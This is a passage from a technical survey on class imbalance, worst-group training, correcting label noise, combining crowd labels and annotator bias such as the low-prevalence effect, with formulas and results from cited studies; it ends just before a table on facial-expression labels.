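*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) uses the balanced error, which averages the error rates of each class. A model that labels every example negative gets 0% of the negatives and 100% of the positives wrong, so its balanced error is 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

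When "yes" cases are rare, a model can predict "no" despite strong evidence for "yes". If 1 case in 100 is a "yes", the odds before considering the evidence are 1 to 99. Evidence that multiplies those odds by 50 raises them to 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, or 0.34. With a threshold of 0.5, the model still predicts "no". If the classes were equally common, the same evidence would give a probability of 0.98.

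The figure of 0.34 is correct, though, because 50 of the 149 cases with this evidence are positive. The problem comes from the threshold of 0.5, which gives equal weight to a missed positive and a false alarm. A hospital that would rather test two healthy people than miss one ill person should use a lower threshold, which doesn't require retraining the model.

Rarity causes more lasting damage by leaving the model few positive examples to learn from. It can also affect annotators, who tend to miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare.

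### Poor results inside a good average

Standard training minimises the average loss over all the examples. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ examples and an average loss of $L_g$, the total is

$$L = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g$$

so a group that makes up 1% of the data contributes 1% of the weight, however badly the model does on it.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, has 162,770 training images that researchers use to train models to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of them show blond men. A model could get every blond man wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained ordinary models on CelebA and two other datasets and measured the accuracy for the worst group in each:

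| Task | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Blond or dark hair (CelebA) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Water bird or land bird (Waterbirds) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MultiNLI) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

In MultiNLI, the imbalance comes partly from the annotators' habits. Crowdworkers asked to write a sentence contradicting another often used words such as "no" or "never". According to counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), 76% of the pairs with such a word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others. The labels may all be correct, but a model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction will do well on average and badly on the 1,521 pairs where the second sentence contains a negation and follows logically from the first.

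A method that optimises an average can fit a small group poorly even when the data are perfectly accurate. Stinson gives the example of k-means, a standard method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by minimising their total distance from the cluster centres. Given one large, spread-out group and a small group far away, k-means with two clusters places both centres inside the large group. A modified objective gives each group its own centre on the same data, so the difference comes entirely from what the method minimises.

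### Reweighting and resampling

The simplest remedy is to make rare examples count for more. Reweighting divides each example's loss by the frequency of its label:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{\pi_{y_i}}\,\ell(\hat p_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $\hat p_i$ is the prediction for example $i$, and $\pi_{y_i}$ is the share of the data with that example's label. If 1% of the labels are "yes", each "yes" has a weight of 100 and each "no" a weight of about 1. Resampling also balances the labels, by showing the model examples with rare labels more often or by discarding some with common labels.

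Reweighting has little effect on a model large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Menon and colleagues explain that a model with zero loss on every example also has zero weighted loss, so it minimizes the training loss whatever the weights are.

Both methods also rely on the labels being correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments are attacks. Annotators find them all, but they also wrongly flag 99 (1%) of the 9,900 harmless comments, so about half of the "attack" labels are wrong. To balance the classes, a team must give each "attack" label about 49 times the weight of a "not an attack" label, and the false alarms receive this extra weight too.

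Rebalancing can appear to repair biased labels. In the medical example, suppose there are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each group is ill. The annotators label 300 women and 450 men as ill. Balancing women against men changes nothing, since their numbers are already equal. But balancing "ill" and "healthy" labels within each sex raises the woman's probability from 0.42 to 0.63 and the man's from 0.63 to 0.68, so the two are now almost equal.

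This is luck, because the weights depend only on how many people have each label. If the labels had been right and only 30% of the women had been ill, the team would have used the same weights. The model would then have given a probability of 0.63 to a woman whose true probability was 0.42. The team cannot tell from the counts whether annotators overlooked ill women or fewer women were ill.

### Logit adjustment

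A model computes a score for each answer, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Menon and colleagues compensate for imbalance by subtracting more from the scores of common answers. The model then chooses the answer $y$ with the highest value of

$$f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the score for answer $y$ in case $x$, $\pi_y$ is the frequency of that answer in the training data, and $\tau$ controls the size of the adjustment. With $\tau = 1$ and two answers, this amounts to saying "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds its base rate. The case with a probability of 0.34 easily passes a threshold of 0.01.

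The adjustment can also take place during training, through the loss

$$\ell(y, f(x)) = -\log \frac{\pi_y^{\tau}\, e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{y'}^{\tau}\, e^{f_{y'}(x)}}$$

The formula already accounts for "no" being common, so the scores need to reflect only the evidence in each case. This loss requires a larger gap between the scores when the right answer is rare and the alternative is common. It therefore still has an effect when the model can separate the classes perfectly, unlike plain reweighting. Menon and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, logit adjustment leads to the lowest possible balanced error, which two earlier ways of modifying the loss do not guarantee.

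Adjusting a trained model works only if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that cases given a probability of 0.34 are positive about 34% of the time. Large neural networks are often overconfident, so $\tau$ may need tuning. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) treats calibration as a necessary condition for unbiased results.

Logit adjustment also assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this for rare classes, since a handful of examples may not show a class's full variety. If the only attacks in a training set are insults, adjusting the scores will not teach the model to recognise veiled threats.

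The method does not remove the bias in the medical example, because it multiplies everyone's odds of illness by the same factor, so the woman's odds remain less than half of the man's. It also minimises the balanced error, which may not be what the user wants. In the case with odds of 50 to 99, about two thirds of the "yes" answers will be false alarms.

### Training for the worst-off group

Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

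$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. During training, the method gives more weight to groups with high losses, so blond men count for more as long as the model classifies them poorly. The method requires a group label for every training example, but not for the people the model later classifies.

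At first the new objective made no difference on CelebA. The models were large enough to memorise the training photos, so even the worst group had almost no training loss. The method worked once the researchers prevented memorisation, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early.

| Restriction | What training minimised | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
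| Standard settings | Average loss | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Standard settings | Worst group's loss | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | Average loss | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Strong penalty | Worst group's loss | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Early stopping | Worst group's loss | 91.8% | 88.3% |

These results are good evidence for Hooker's position. The photos and labels stayed the same, yet the worst group's accuracy ranged from 25% to 88% depending on how the researchers trained the model. Improving the worst group's accuracy lowered average accuracy by about three points.

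Idrissi and colleagues then showed that simply balancing the data does nearly as well. They tested several methods on the three datasets above and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows accuracy for the worst group.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
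| Reweighting classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Cutting every group to the size of the smallest | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Worst-group training | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Worst-group training was clearly ahead only on MultiNLI. On CelebA, cutting the groups to equal size discarded about 97% of the photos, yet this method came within about a point of worst-group training and was much faster. This suggests that collecting more of the same data may do little for a neglected group.

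Standard training did far better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in those of Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues chose every model's settings and stopping point by its worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points on average, depending on the method. A team that cannot label groups throughout its training data may therefore gain a lot from labelling them in a much smaller validation set.

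The success of balancing also makes the dispute between LeCun and Hooker less clear-cut. Discarding photos changes the data and reweighting changes the loss, but weighting a photo ten times as heavily adds the same amount to the total loss as including ten copies of it.

These experiments used image and language models that are now old. The benefit also depends on choosing suitable groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared several methods on four datasets. Groups based on the attribute behind the misleading pattern generally improved results, while most other groupings made them worse. Even a low rate of errors in the group labels made one method perform worse.

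Errors in the main labels cause a different problem. If annotators label 60% of certainly ill women and 90% of certainly ill men as ill, the lowest average loss a model can reach is 0.67 for these women and 0.33 for these men. Worst-group training would therefore focus on the women. But it calculates loss from the faulty labels, so it would push the model towards predicting a 0.6 probability of illness for women who are certainly ill.

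### Correcting for known error rates

A team that knows how often annotators make each kind of mistake can allow for it in the loss. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, start from a table of error rates, which they call $T$. For the women in the medical example, it would be:

| True condition | Labelled ill | Labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|
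| Ill | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Healthy | 0 | 1 |

Their "forward" correction uses the table to convert the model's prediction about the patient into a prediction about the label. It then compares that with the label the annotator gave:

$$\ell^{\rightarrow}(j) = -\log \sum_k T_{kj}\,\hat p_k$$

where $j$ is the label, $\hat p_k$ is the model's probability that the true answer is $k$, and $T_{kj}$ is the share of cases with true answer $k$ that receive label $j$. If the model gives a woman a probability of illness $\hat p$, the predicted chance of an "ill" label is $0.6\hat p$. Since 42% of women with her record have that label, the loss is lowest when $0.6\hat p = 0.42$, so the model learns the true probability, 0.7.

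The "backward" correction changes the losses instead. A woman labelled healthy has the usual loss for "healthy", while a woman labelled ill has the loss

$$\frac{\ell(\text{ill}) - 0.4\,\ell(\text{healthy})}{0.6}$$

For a woman who is ill, the first case happens 40% of the time and the second 60%. The average is $0.4\,\ell(\text{healthy}) + \ell(\text{ill}) - 0.4\,\ell(\text{healthy})$, which equals $\ell(\text{ill})$, the loss she would have had with a correct label. In theory, minimizing either corrected loss gives the right answer, but the forward version did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

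Each group needs its own table. If a team uses the average miss rate of 25% for everyone, the corrected probabilities are 0.42/0.75 = 0.56 for the woman and 0.63/0.75 = 0.84 for the man. Both would now get the tests, but the gap between them grows from 0.21 to 0.28. For a woman and a man who each have a true probability of 0.6, the corrected probabilities would be 0.48 and 0.72, so the hospital would again test only the man.

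### Fairness rules and biased labels

Instead of correcting the labels, a team might require the model to treat groups equally. A common rule requires the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model identifies, to be the same for each group. The team can calculate these rates only from the labels it has.

Wang and colleagues used Adult, a dataset of census records, to show how this can go wrong. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random, left the men's labels unchanged, and trained one model normally and another with the rule. The rule brought the true positive rates within two percentage points of each other, but the false positive rate rose from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men. Accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men. This probably happened because many women labelled positive were really negative, so the model could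 match the rates only by classifying most people as positive.

The same rule would work better in the medical example, where annotators miss some ill women but label no healthy patients as ill. If the misses are random, the women labelled ill are typical of all ill women, so equal rates among patients labelled ill would mean equal rates among patients who are ill. Whether a fairness rule helps or harms therefore depends on the kind of labelling error, which cannot be seen in the labels. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes a way to correct labels before training, also warns that label errors can make some fairness methods produce more biased models than ordinary training does.

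Wang and colleagues combined a separate correction for each group with a fairness rule that required equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. They tested this on five datasets to which they had added errors at different rates for different groups. For the two-answer version of the backward correction, the table shows the largest remaining gap between groups in either rate, followed by accuracy. All figures come from test data without the added errors.

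| Dataset | No correction | Corrected with the true error rates | Corrected with estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.4 points, 76% | 1.5 points, 81% | 1.4 points, 76% |
| Arrests, four groups | 12.9 points, 54% | 0.9 points, 66% | 2.5 points, 59% |
| Violent crime, four groups | 7.2 points, 52% | 4.8 points, 53% | 7.8 points, 55% |
| Law school | 2.7 points, 90% | 0.4 points, 90% | 2.0 points, 90% |
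| German credit | 2.7 points, 71% | 11.8 points, 69% | 11.1 points, 72% |

The correction usually made the model fairer, sometimes much fairer. It failed on the German credit data, perhaps because that dataset covers only 1,000 people. Using estimated rates also eliminated all of the improvement in accuracy on Adult and more than half of it on the arrest data.

A second method, peer loss, was more reliable and reduced the gap on all five datasets, including German credit. It subtracts the loss the model would have on randomly mismatched cases and labels, so the model gains little from predictions that would fit anyone's label. It needs only the sum of a group's two error rates.

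### Where the error rates come from

Wang and colleagues added the errors themselves, so they knew the true error rates. The errors also depended only on a person's group and true answer, as the correction assumes. But real annotators are more likely to miss subtle cases than obvious ones.

The usual ways of estimating annotators' error rates from the labels alone can fail when those rates vary within a class. Patrini and colleagues assume that each class has some "perfect examples", cases that certainly belong to it. If a model trained on the uncorrected labels gives a woman who is certainly ill a probability of 0.6, then annotators must miss 40% of such women. But if annotators recognise nearly every woman with textbook symptoms and miss most of those with unusual ones, the miss rate estimated from the perfect examples would be close to zero, and the correction would barely reduce the bias.

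Overestimating the errors also does harm. When Wang and colleagues applied the backward correction to the Adult dataset without adding any errors, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% and the gap between groups grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points. The researchers suspect that estimating the error rates caused the decline, although the original labels may contain some errors.

The alternative is to check a sample of labels against something more reliable, such as a biopsy. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) points out that existing remedies require true labels or a known bias, but biased labels are mainly a problem where true labels are expensive or impossible to get.

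Class imbalance adds to the expense. To estimate a miss rate of about 40% to within five percentage points, a team needs around 370 women who are truly ill. The missed cases are among the women labelled healthy, so the team cannot recheck only those labelled ill. If 1% of women have the disease, the team would have to test about 37,000 women chosen at random, and then do the same for every other group.

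Checking labels against a second doctor's opinion is cheaper than checking them against a biopsy, but a doctor who overlooks the same symptoms as the annotators will confirm their mistakes, and the measured miss rate will be too low. For labels such as "offensive", a team has to decide whose judgement counts as correct before it can measure error rates.

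## Whether shared biases cancel out when many people label

The usual defence against labelling errors is to collect several labels for each item and keep the majority's answer. It works if annotators are usually right and make their mistakes on different items.

### When a majority beats one annotator

Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, so the second case has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. The total is

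$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the gain over a single annotator:

$$P_3 - p = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The gain is positive when $p$ is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. A larger group increases the effect in both directions.

| One annotator is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 9 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.901 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.267 |

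Majority voting can fail on some items even when annotators' average accuracy is good, because their accuracy can vary between items. Suppose a fifth of the comments in a dataset are jokes in a dialect that annotators misread. They label 30% of these jokes correctly and 80% of the other comments, so their average accuracy is 70%. A majority of nine annotators is right on 10% of the jokes and 98% of the other comments, or about 80% overall. With enough annotators, the majority would be wrong about nearly every joke.

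### When annotators make the same mistakes

Errors are correlated when annotators tend to make them on the same items, for example because everyone saw the items in the same order. If every pair of annotators has the same correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the average of $n$ votes is only as stable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, ten annotators are worth 2.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth only 3.3. If a team knows nothing about how the errors are related, no way of combining the labels can be guaranteed to beat the single best labeller, according to a result cited in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023). The clearest case is a group whose members always give identical answers.

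*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much voting helps with real annotators. Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 50,000 training photos in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. Single labels were wrong 17% to 18% of the time. Majority labels were wrong 9% of the time, close to the roughly 8% expected if the annotators' errors were independent.

The workers shared some mistakes, though. All three agreed on 60.27% of the photos but were all right on only 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong answer for about 240 photos. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong categories, they would have agreed on a wrong answer for about three photos.

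Shared errors were a bigger problem with harder categories. Wei and colleagues collected one label per photo for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The most common label for photos of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong, so adding more annotators of the same kind might well have made the majority labels for these categories less accurate.

Combining labels can also be a poor choice when each item has only a few. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) found that models tended to learn better from three separate labels per photo than from one combined label. Combining them worked better when each photo had about 50 labels and the labels contained fewer errors.

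### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene published a widely used alternative in 1979, which estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for viewers' engagement, used it in these steps:

1. Estimate the most likely answer for each item from the annotators' labels, for example by majority vote.
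2. Treat those answers as correct and work out how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle or a set number of rounds is over.

In the third step, the probability that item $i$ has true answer $k$ is

$$p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,\ell_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of items with answer $k$, $\ell_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s label for item $i$, and $C^{(j)}_{k,\ell}$ is the chance that annotator $j$ gives label $\ell$ when the true answer is $k$. Suppose attacks and harmless comments are equally common. An annotator who is right 90% of the time calls a comment an attack, and two who are each right 60% of the time call it harmless. The odds that it is an attack are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the algorithm labels it an attack even though most of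 the annotators called it harmless.

The multiplication is valid only if annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is known. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the method's error rate can become exponentially small under the model's assumptions. But if most annotators share a mistake, the algorithm can trust the wrong people. Suppose annotators A and B misread dialect jokes and annotator C makes no mistakes:

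| Comments | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 20 | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Dialect jokes | 20 | Attack | Attack | Harmless |
| Other harmless comments | 60 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

The majority vote gives 40 attacks. Compared with these answers, A and B make no mistakes, while C appears to miss half of all attacks. The next round therefore gives the same answers, and the algorithm stops. The majority's answers would be a better fit than C's even if the algorithm started from C's. If errors were independent, A and B would be very unlikely to make the same 20 mistakes, so the model fits the labels better if C is wrong.

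A method that assumes annotators make mistakes independently can pick the wrong label even when it has every annotator's true error rates. In an example from *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), three language models act as annotators and two of them tend to make the same mistakes. The method picks the wrong label because it counts the pair's agreement as two separate pieces of evidence.

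*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) describes later versions of the Dawid and Skene model that allow for difficult items, groups of similar workers and correlated behaviour. A team can also supply some reliable answers at the start. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-checked labels to set the initial error rates of two language models. This helps only if the people who checked the labels don't make the same errors as the models.

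### Why further checks may not help

Asking more reviewers can increase a team's confidence in a wrong label. Suppose reviewers usually approve correct labels 73% of the time and wrong ones 27%, but a shared preference for longer texts makes them approve certain wrong labels as often as correct ones.

A team that treats the reviews as independent multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 2.7 for each approval and divides them by 2.7 for each rejection. Ten reviews of one of these wrong labels produce about 7.3 approvals and 2.7 rejections on average, so a team that began with even odds ends up about 99% sure that the wrong label is correct. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that this confidence approaches certainty as reviews accumulate, if the bias is strong enough to outweigh the reviewers' ability to recognise errors.

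They also show the result when the calculation allows for the bias. Suppose the label has an even chance of being correct and reviewers have a 20% chance of sharing the bias. The estimated probability that the label is correct then approaches 80% and stays there, because further reviews can't distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that the bias favours. Distinguishing them takes evidence that the bias affects differently, perhaps a new label from someone who hasn't seen the old one.

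In simulations, tracking how correctness and bias were linked, instead of estimating them separately, reduced the expected cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65%. This gain is modest, and the method had already been given the correct strength of each bias, which a team wouldn't have for a bias it doesn't suspect.

### Finding suspicious labels with a model

Many datasets have only one label per item, so there is no disagreement to analyse. Confident learning, a method described by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, looks instead for labels that a trained model finds unlikely. Like Beyer and colleagues' clean-up of ImageNet, it checks each label with a model that was not trained on it. It then sets a threshold for each answer $j$:

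$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j; x)$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of items labelled $j$, and $\hat p(j;x)$ is the predicted probability of $j$ for item $x$. The threshold $t_j$ is the model's average confidence in $j$ across the items labelled $j$. If an item is labelled $i$ but its predicted probability of another label $j$ is at least $t_j$, the method counts it as a likely $j$. When several labels reach their thresholds, the method uses the most probable one.

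For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". If a photo is labelled "fox" but the model assigns it probabilities of 0.10 for "fox" and 0.85 for "dog", it probably shows a dog. Separate thresholds keep the method from flagging too many items merely because the model is overconfident about one category.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten well-known datasets. Five crowdworkers checked each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. The workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors on average, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong.

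The method saves a lot of checking, but its success varied by dataset. Workers confirmed errors in 275 of 307 flagged labels in AudioSet, a collection of sound clips, but in only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10's test set. In ImageNet they confirmed errors in 5.8% of the validation labels, about half the share that Volkov and colleagues found when they relabelled the same photos in 2026. The workers' corrections were occasionally wrong even when all five agreed.

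All three of Wei and colleagues' workers contradicted the official CIFAR-10 label on 240 training photos (0.48%). In some of these cases the workers may have been right, because the official labels also contain errors. Confirmed errors make up a similar share of the test labels, 0.54%.

#### How a shared error escapes

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer. Wei and colleagues found that real annotators' errors also depend on the image, which violates this assumption.

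Suppose annotators call 75% of real attacks and 80% of dialect jokes "attack", and they rarely make mistakes on other comments. A model that can recognise the dialect will give the jokes a probability of about 0.8 for "attack". The threshold for "attack" is a little below 0.8, so the method will accept the jokes wrongly labelled "attack" and flag the ones correctly labelled "harmless". A team that deleted the flagged items would remove the few correct labels on the jokes and leave the shared error in place.

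### Missing what is rare

When positive cases are rare, people say "no" more readily, so they miss more of the positives and raise fewer false alarms. This shared error, called the prevalence effect, matters for fraud, factory defects and disease, where a miss can do serious harm.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets such as tumours or weapons in luggage. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 on a standardised scale where 0.8 is usually considered large. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the true shift may be below 1.80.

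The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms a "no", which may teach people to expect another. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found the same pattern in novices and medical professionals who looked for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells when their share fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly.

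Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more cautious about reporting fractures when fractures were rare, but novices became more willing to report them. A team therefore can't assume that its annotators need encouragement to answer "yes" more often.

### A field experiment on rare cells

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting removes the prevalence effect. They first reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of blast cells and other white blood cells. The students knew what share of each batch was cancerous.

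When 10% of the cells were blast cells, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average. Epping and colleagues drew random groups of one, three, five and seven judgements per image and took the majority answer. Larger groups missed more blast cells when the share was 10%, and raised more false alarms when it was 90%. In nearly all the other conditions, larger groups made fewer errors of both kinds.

This agrees with the formula for majority votes, since the average student missed 51.1% of blast cells, slightly more than half. But if every student had the same chance of missing every blast cell, a majority vote of seven students would miss only about 52.4%. The result shows that extra labels can fail to help, though it depends on an extreme case.

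#### Changing the feedback and the question

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Users received no feedback on two thirds of the images, and 20% of these showed blast cells. The other third had known answers, which the app used to give feedback and rank the competitors.

Epping and colleagues randomly divided users into four groups. Blast cells made up 20% of the feedback images for two groups and 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no to whether an image showed a blast cell, and the other used a slider to give the probability that it did. The researchers averaged nine people's answers to make each crowd label.

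Balanced feedback reduced misses on the images without feedback, even though blast cells were still as rare in those images. It also increased false alarms, so it made people less reluctant to say "yes" without necessarily making them better at the task. An earlier study on the same app, *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), supports this explanation. It analysed more than 300,000 judgements of skin lesions and found that people stayed more reluctant to say "yes" after a round of feedback with few cancers, and less reluctant after a round with many.

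Asking for probabilities also reduced the crowd's misses when the feedback was unbalanced. Someone who leans towards "no" but isn't sure can answer 40%, while a yes-or-no question records only "no".

#### Recalibrating the answers

Epping and colleagues next used the feedback images to correct the probabilities. If $p$ is the original probability and $q$ the corrected one, the correction changes the odds of a blast cell as follows:

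$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{\beta}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The researchers chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to make the corrected probabilities fit the known answers as well as possible. A positive $\beta$ raises every probability, and an $\alpha$ above 1 pushes them further apart. For example, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1.5$, a probability of 0.35 becomes 0.57, which turns a doubtful "no" into a "yes", while 0.10 becomes 0.05 and remains a confident "no".

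The researchers corrected each person's answers, averaged them, and then corrected the averages. The table shows the share of blast cells missed when blast cells made up 20% of the feedback images.

| Type of answer | Individuals | Crowd of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probability | 35–40% | Below 28% |
| Probability, corrected for each person | 58% | About 55% |
| Probability, corrected for each person and then for the crowd | – | About 9% |

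The crowd correction reduced misses to about 9% while keeping false alarms at around 3%. It also made misses fall steadily as the crowd grew, whereas without it they stayed near 55% however many people's answers the researchers averaged.

Correcting individuals alone led to many more misses. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person saw too few feedback images for a stable correction. Someone who completed the minimum of 200 images would have seen only about 13 blast cells with feedback.

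Another reason is probably that averaging doesn't fully combine the evidence that different people notice. If only 20% of cells are cancerous, a person with little skill should give a probability near 20% for almost every image, which is well calibrated but leads to a "no" every time. If nine people each see separate signs of cancer and answer 40%, their combined evidence may justify a much higher probability, but the average is still 40%. In the individually corrected data, about 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% showed blast cells.

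The experiment did not test the crowd correction on its own. Correcting the averages of people's original answers might have worked as well and would have been simpler.

#### Networks trained on the labels

Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images against the experts' answers. Networks trained on yes-or-no labels from the group with unbalanced feedback missed 24% of blast cells, compared with 28% in the labels themselves. Among the networks in the unbalanced condition, those trained on probabilities missed fewer, and those trained on the crowd-corrected labels missed the fewest. Balanced feedback also reduced the networks' misses but again led to more false alarms. Every network's probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels it was trained on, so teams that rely on these probabilities may need to correct them again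 after training.

The study covered one task with two possible answers and tested only two levels of feedback. Its remedies depend on images with known answers. Voting did not remove the crowd's bias, and the researchers needed the experts' labels to measure and correct it.

### When there is no answer key

Teams labelling personal attacks or offensive jokes have no equivalent of the experts' cell labels, but they can still look for signs that annotators' errors are related. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) describes a test that uses four labellers. If errors are independent, the pattern of agreement among any three labellers is enough to estimate each one's accuracy. The test makes these estimates for every group of three. In the paper's experiments with computer classifiers, the estimates from different groups matched when the errors were nearly independent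 and conflicted when the errors were strongly correlated.

The test can miss an error that all the labellers share. If all four labellers mistake the same jokes for attacks and otherwise err independently, the estimates will match, but they will measure how well each labeller reproduces the shared mistake.

A randomised experiment can reveal some of these errors. A team could randomly split annotators into two large groups and, for one group, change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the questions. If the two majorities still differ with many annotators per item, the difference is a shared bias that voting has not removed, though the experiment doesn't show which majority is right. Hate-speech experiments by Beck and by Kern and colleagues varied the labelling screen in this way, but collected too few labels per tweet to show whether large majorities would differ.

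To settle that, the team needs evidence from outside the crowd, and the right evidence depends on how the label is defined. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment partly by whether it would make people leave a discussion. A site could measure this by randomly hiding some comments from some readers and comparing how many readers stay. If comments in a dialect drive away fewer readers than other comments with the same toxicity label, the crowd has overrated their toxicity.

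If just as many readers leave, the labels fit the definition, but the readers may share the annotators' prejudice. More labels wouldn't fix that, because the problem would then be the definition. Where a label only records opinion and there is no single correct answer, a larger crowd gives a more precise measure of what that crowd thinks, but it can't correct for leaving other people out.

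## Whether it matters who does the labelling

Hiring a more varied group of annotators will reduce prejudice in the labels only if people from different backgrounds label differently. If men and women both expect women to look happier, all-male, all-female and mixed teams will produce the same biased labels. Evidence that annotators judge some people by a different standard therefore does not show which annotators do so.

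### Stereotypes about the people in the data

Annotators can introduce stereotypes when they describe photos and videos. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) cites a study by van Miltenburg that found evidence of stereotyping in crowdsourced descriptions of a popular set of Flickr photos. *Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) describes an experiment by Shaoyang Fan, Jahna Otterbacher and colleagues in which annotators in the United States labelled short videos of people washing their hands in richer and poorer countries. The annotators were more negative about videos from Africa than about those from Asia, and more positive about families with higher incomes.

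Some of these labels may have been accurate, since a richer family may have a cleaner basin. To isolate the effect of a stereotype, researchers have to compare people who differ in sex or race but are doing the same thing.

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, made such a comparison for smiles. Psychologists code facial expressions by their muscle movements, and define a happy face as one with raised cheeks and lip corners pulled up. Chen and Joo used a program to detect these two movements, then asked whether men and women with the same movements were equally likely to have the label "happy":

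$$P(\text{happy} \mid \text{cheeks}, \text{lips}, \text{man}) = P(\text{happy} \mid \text{cheeks}, \text{lips}, \text{woman})$$

The table gives the share of faces labelled "happy" when the program detected both movements.

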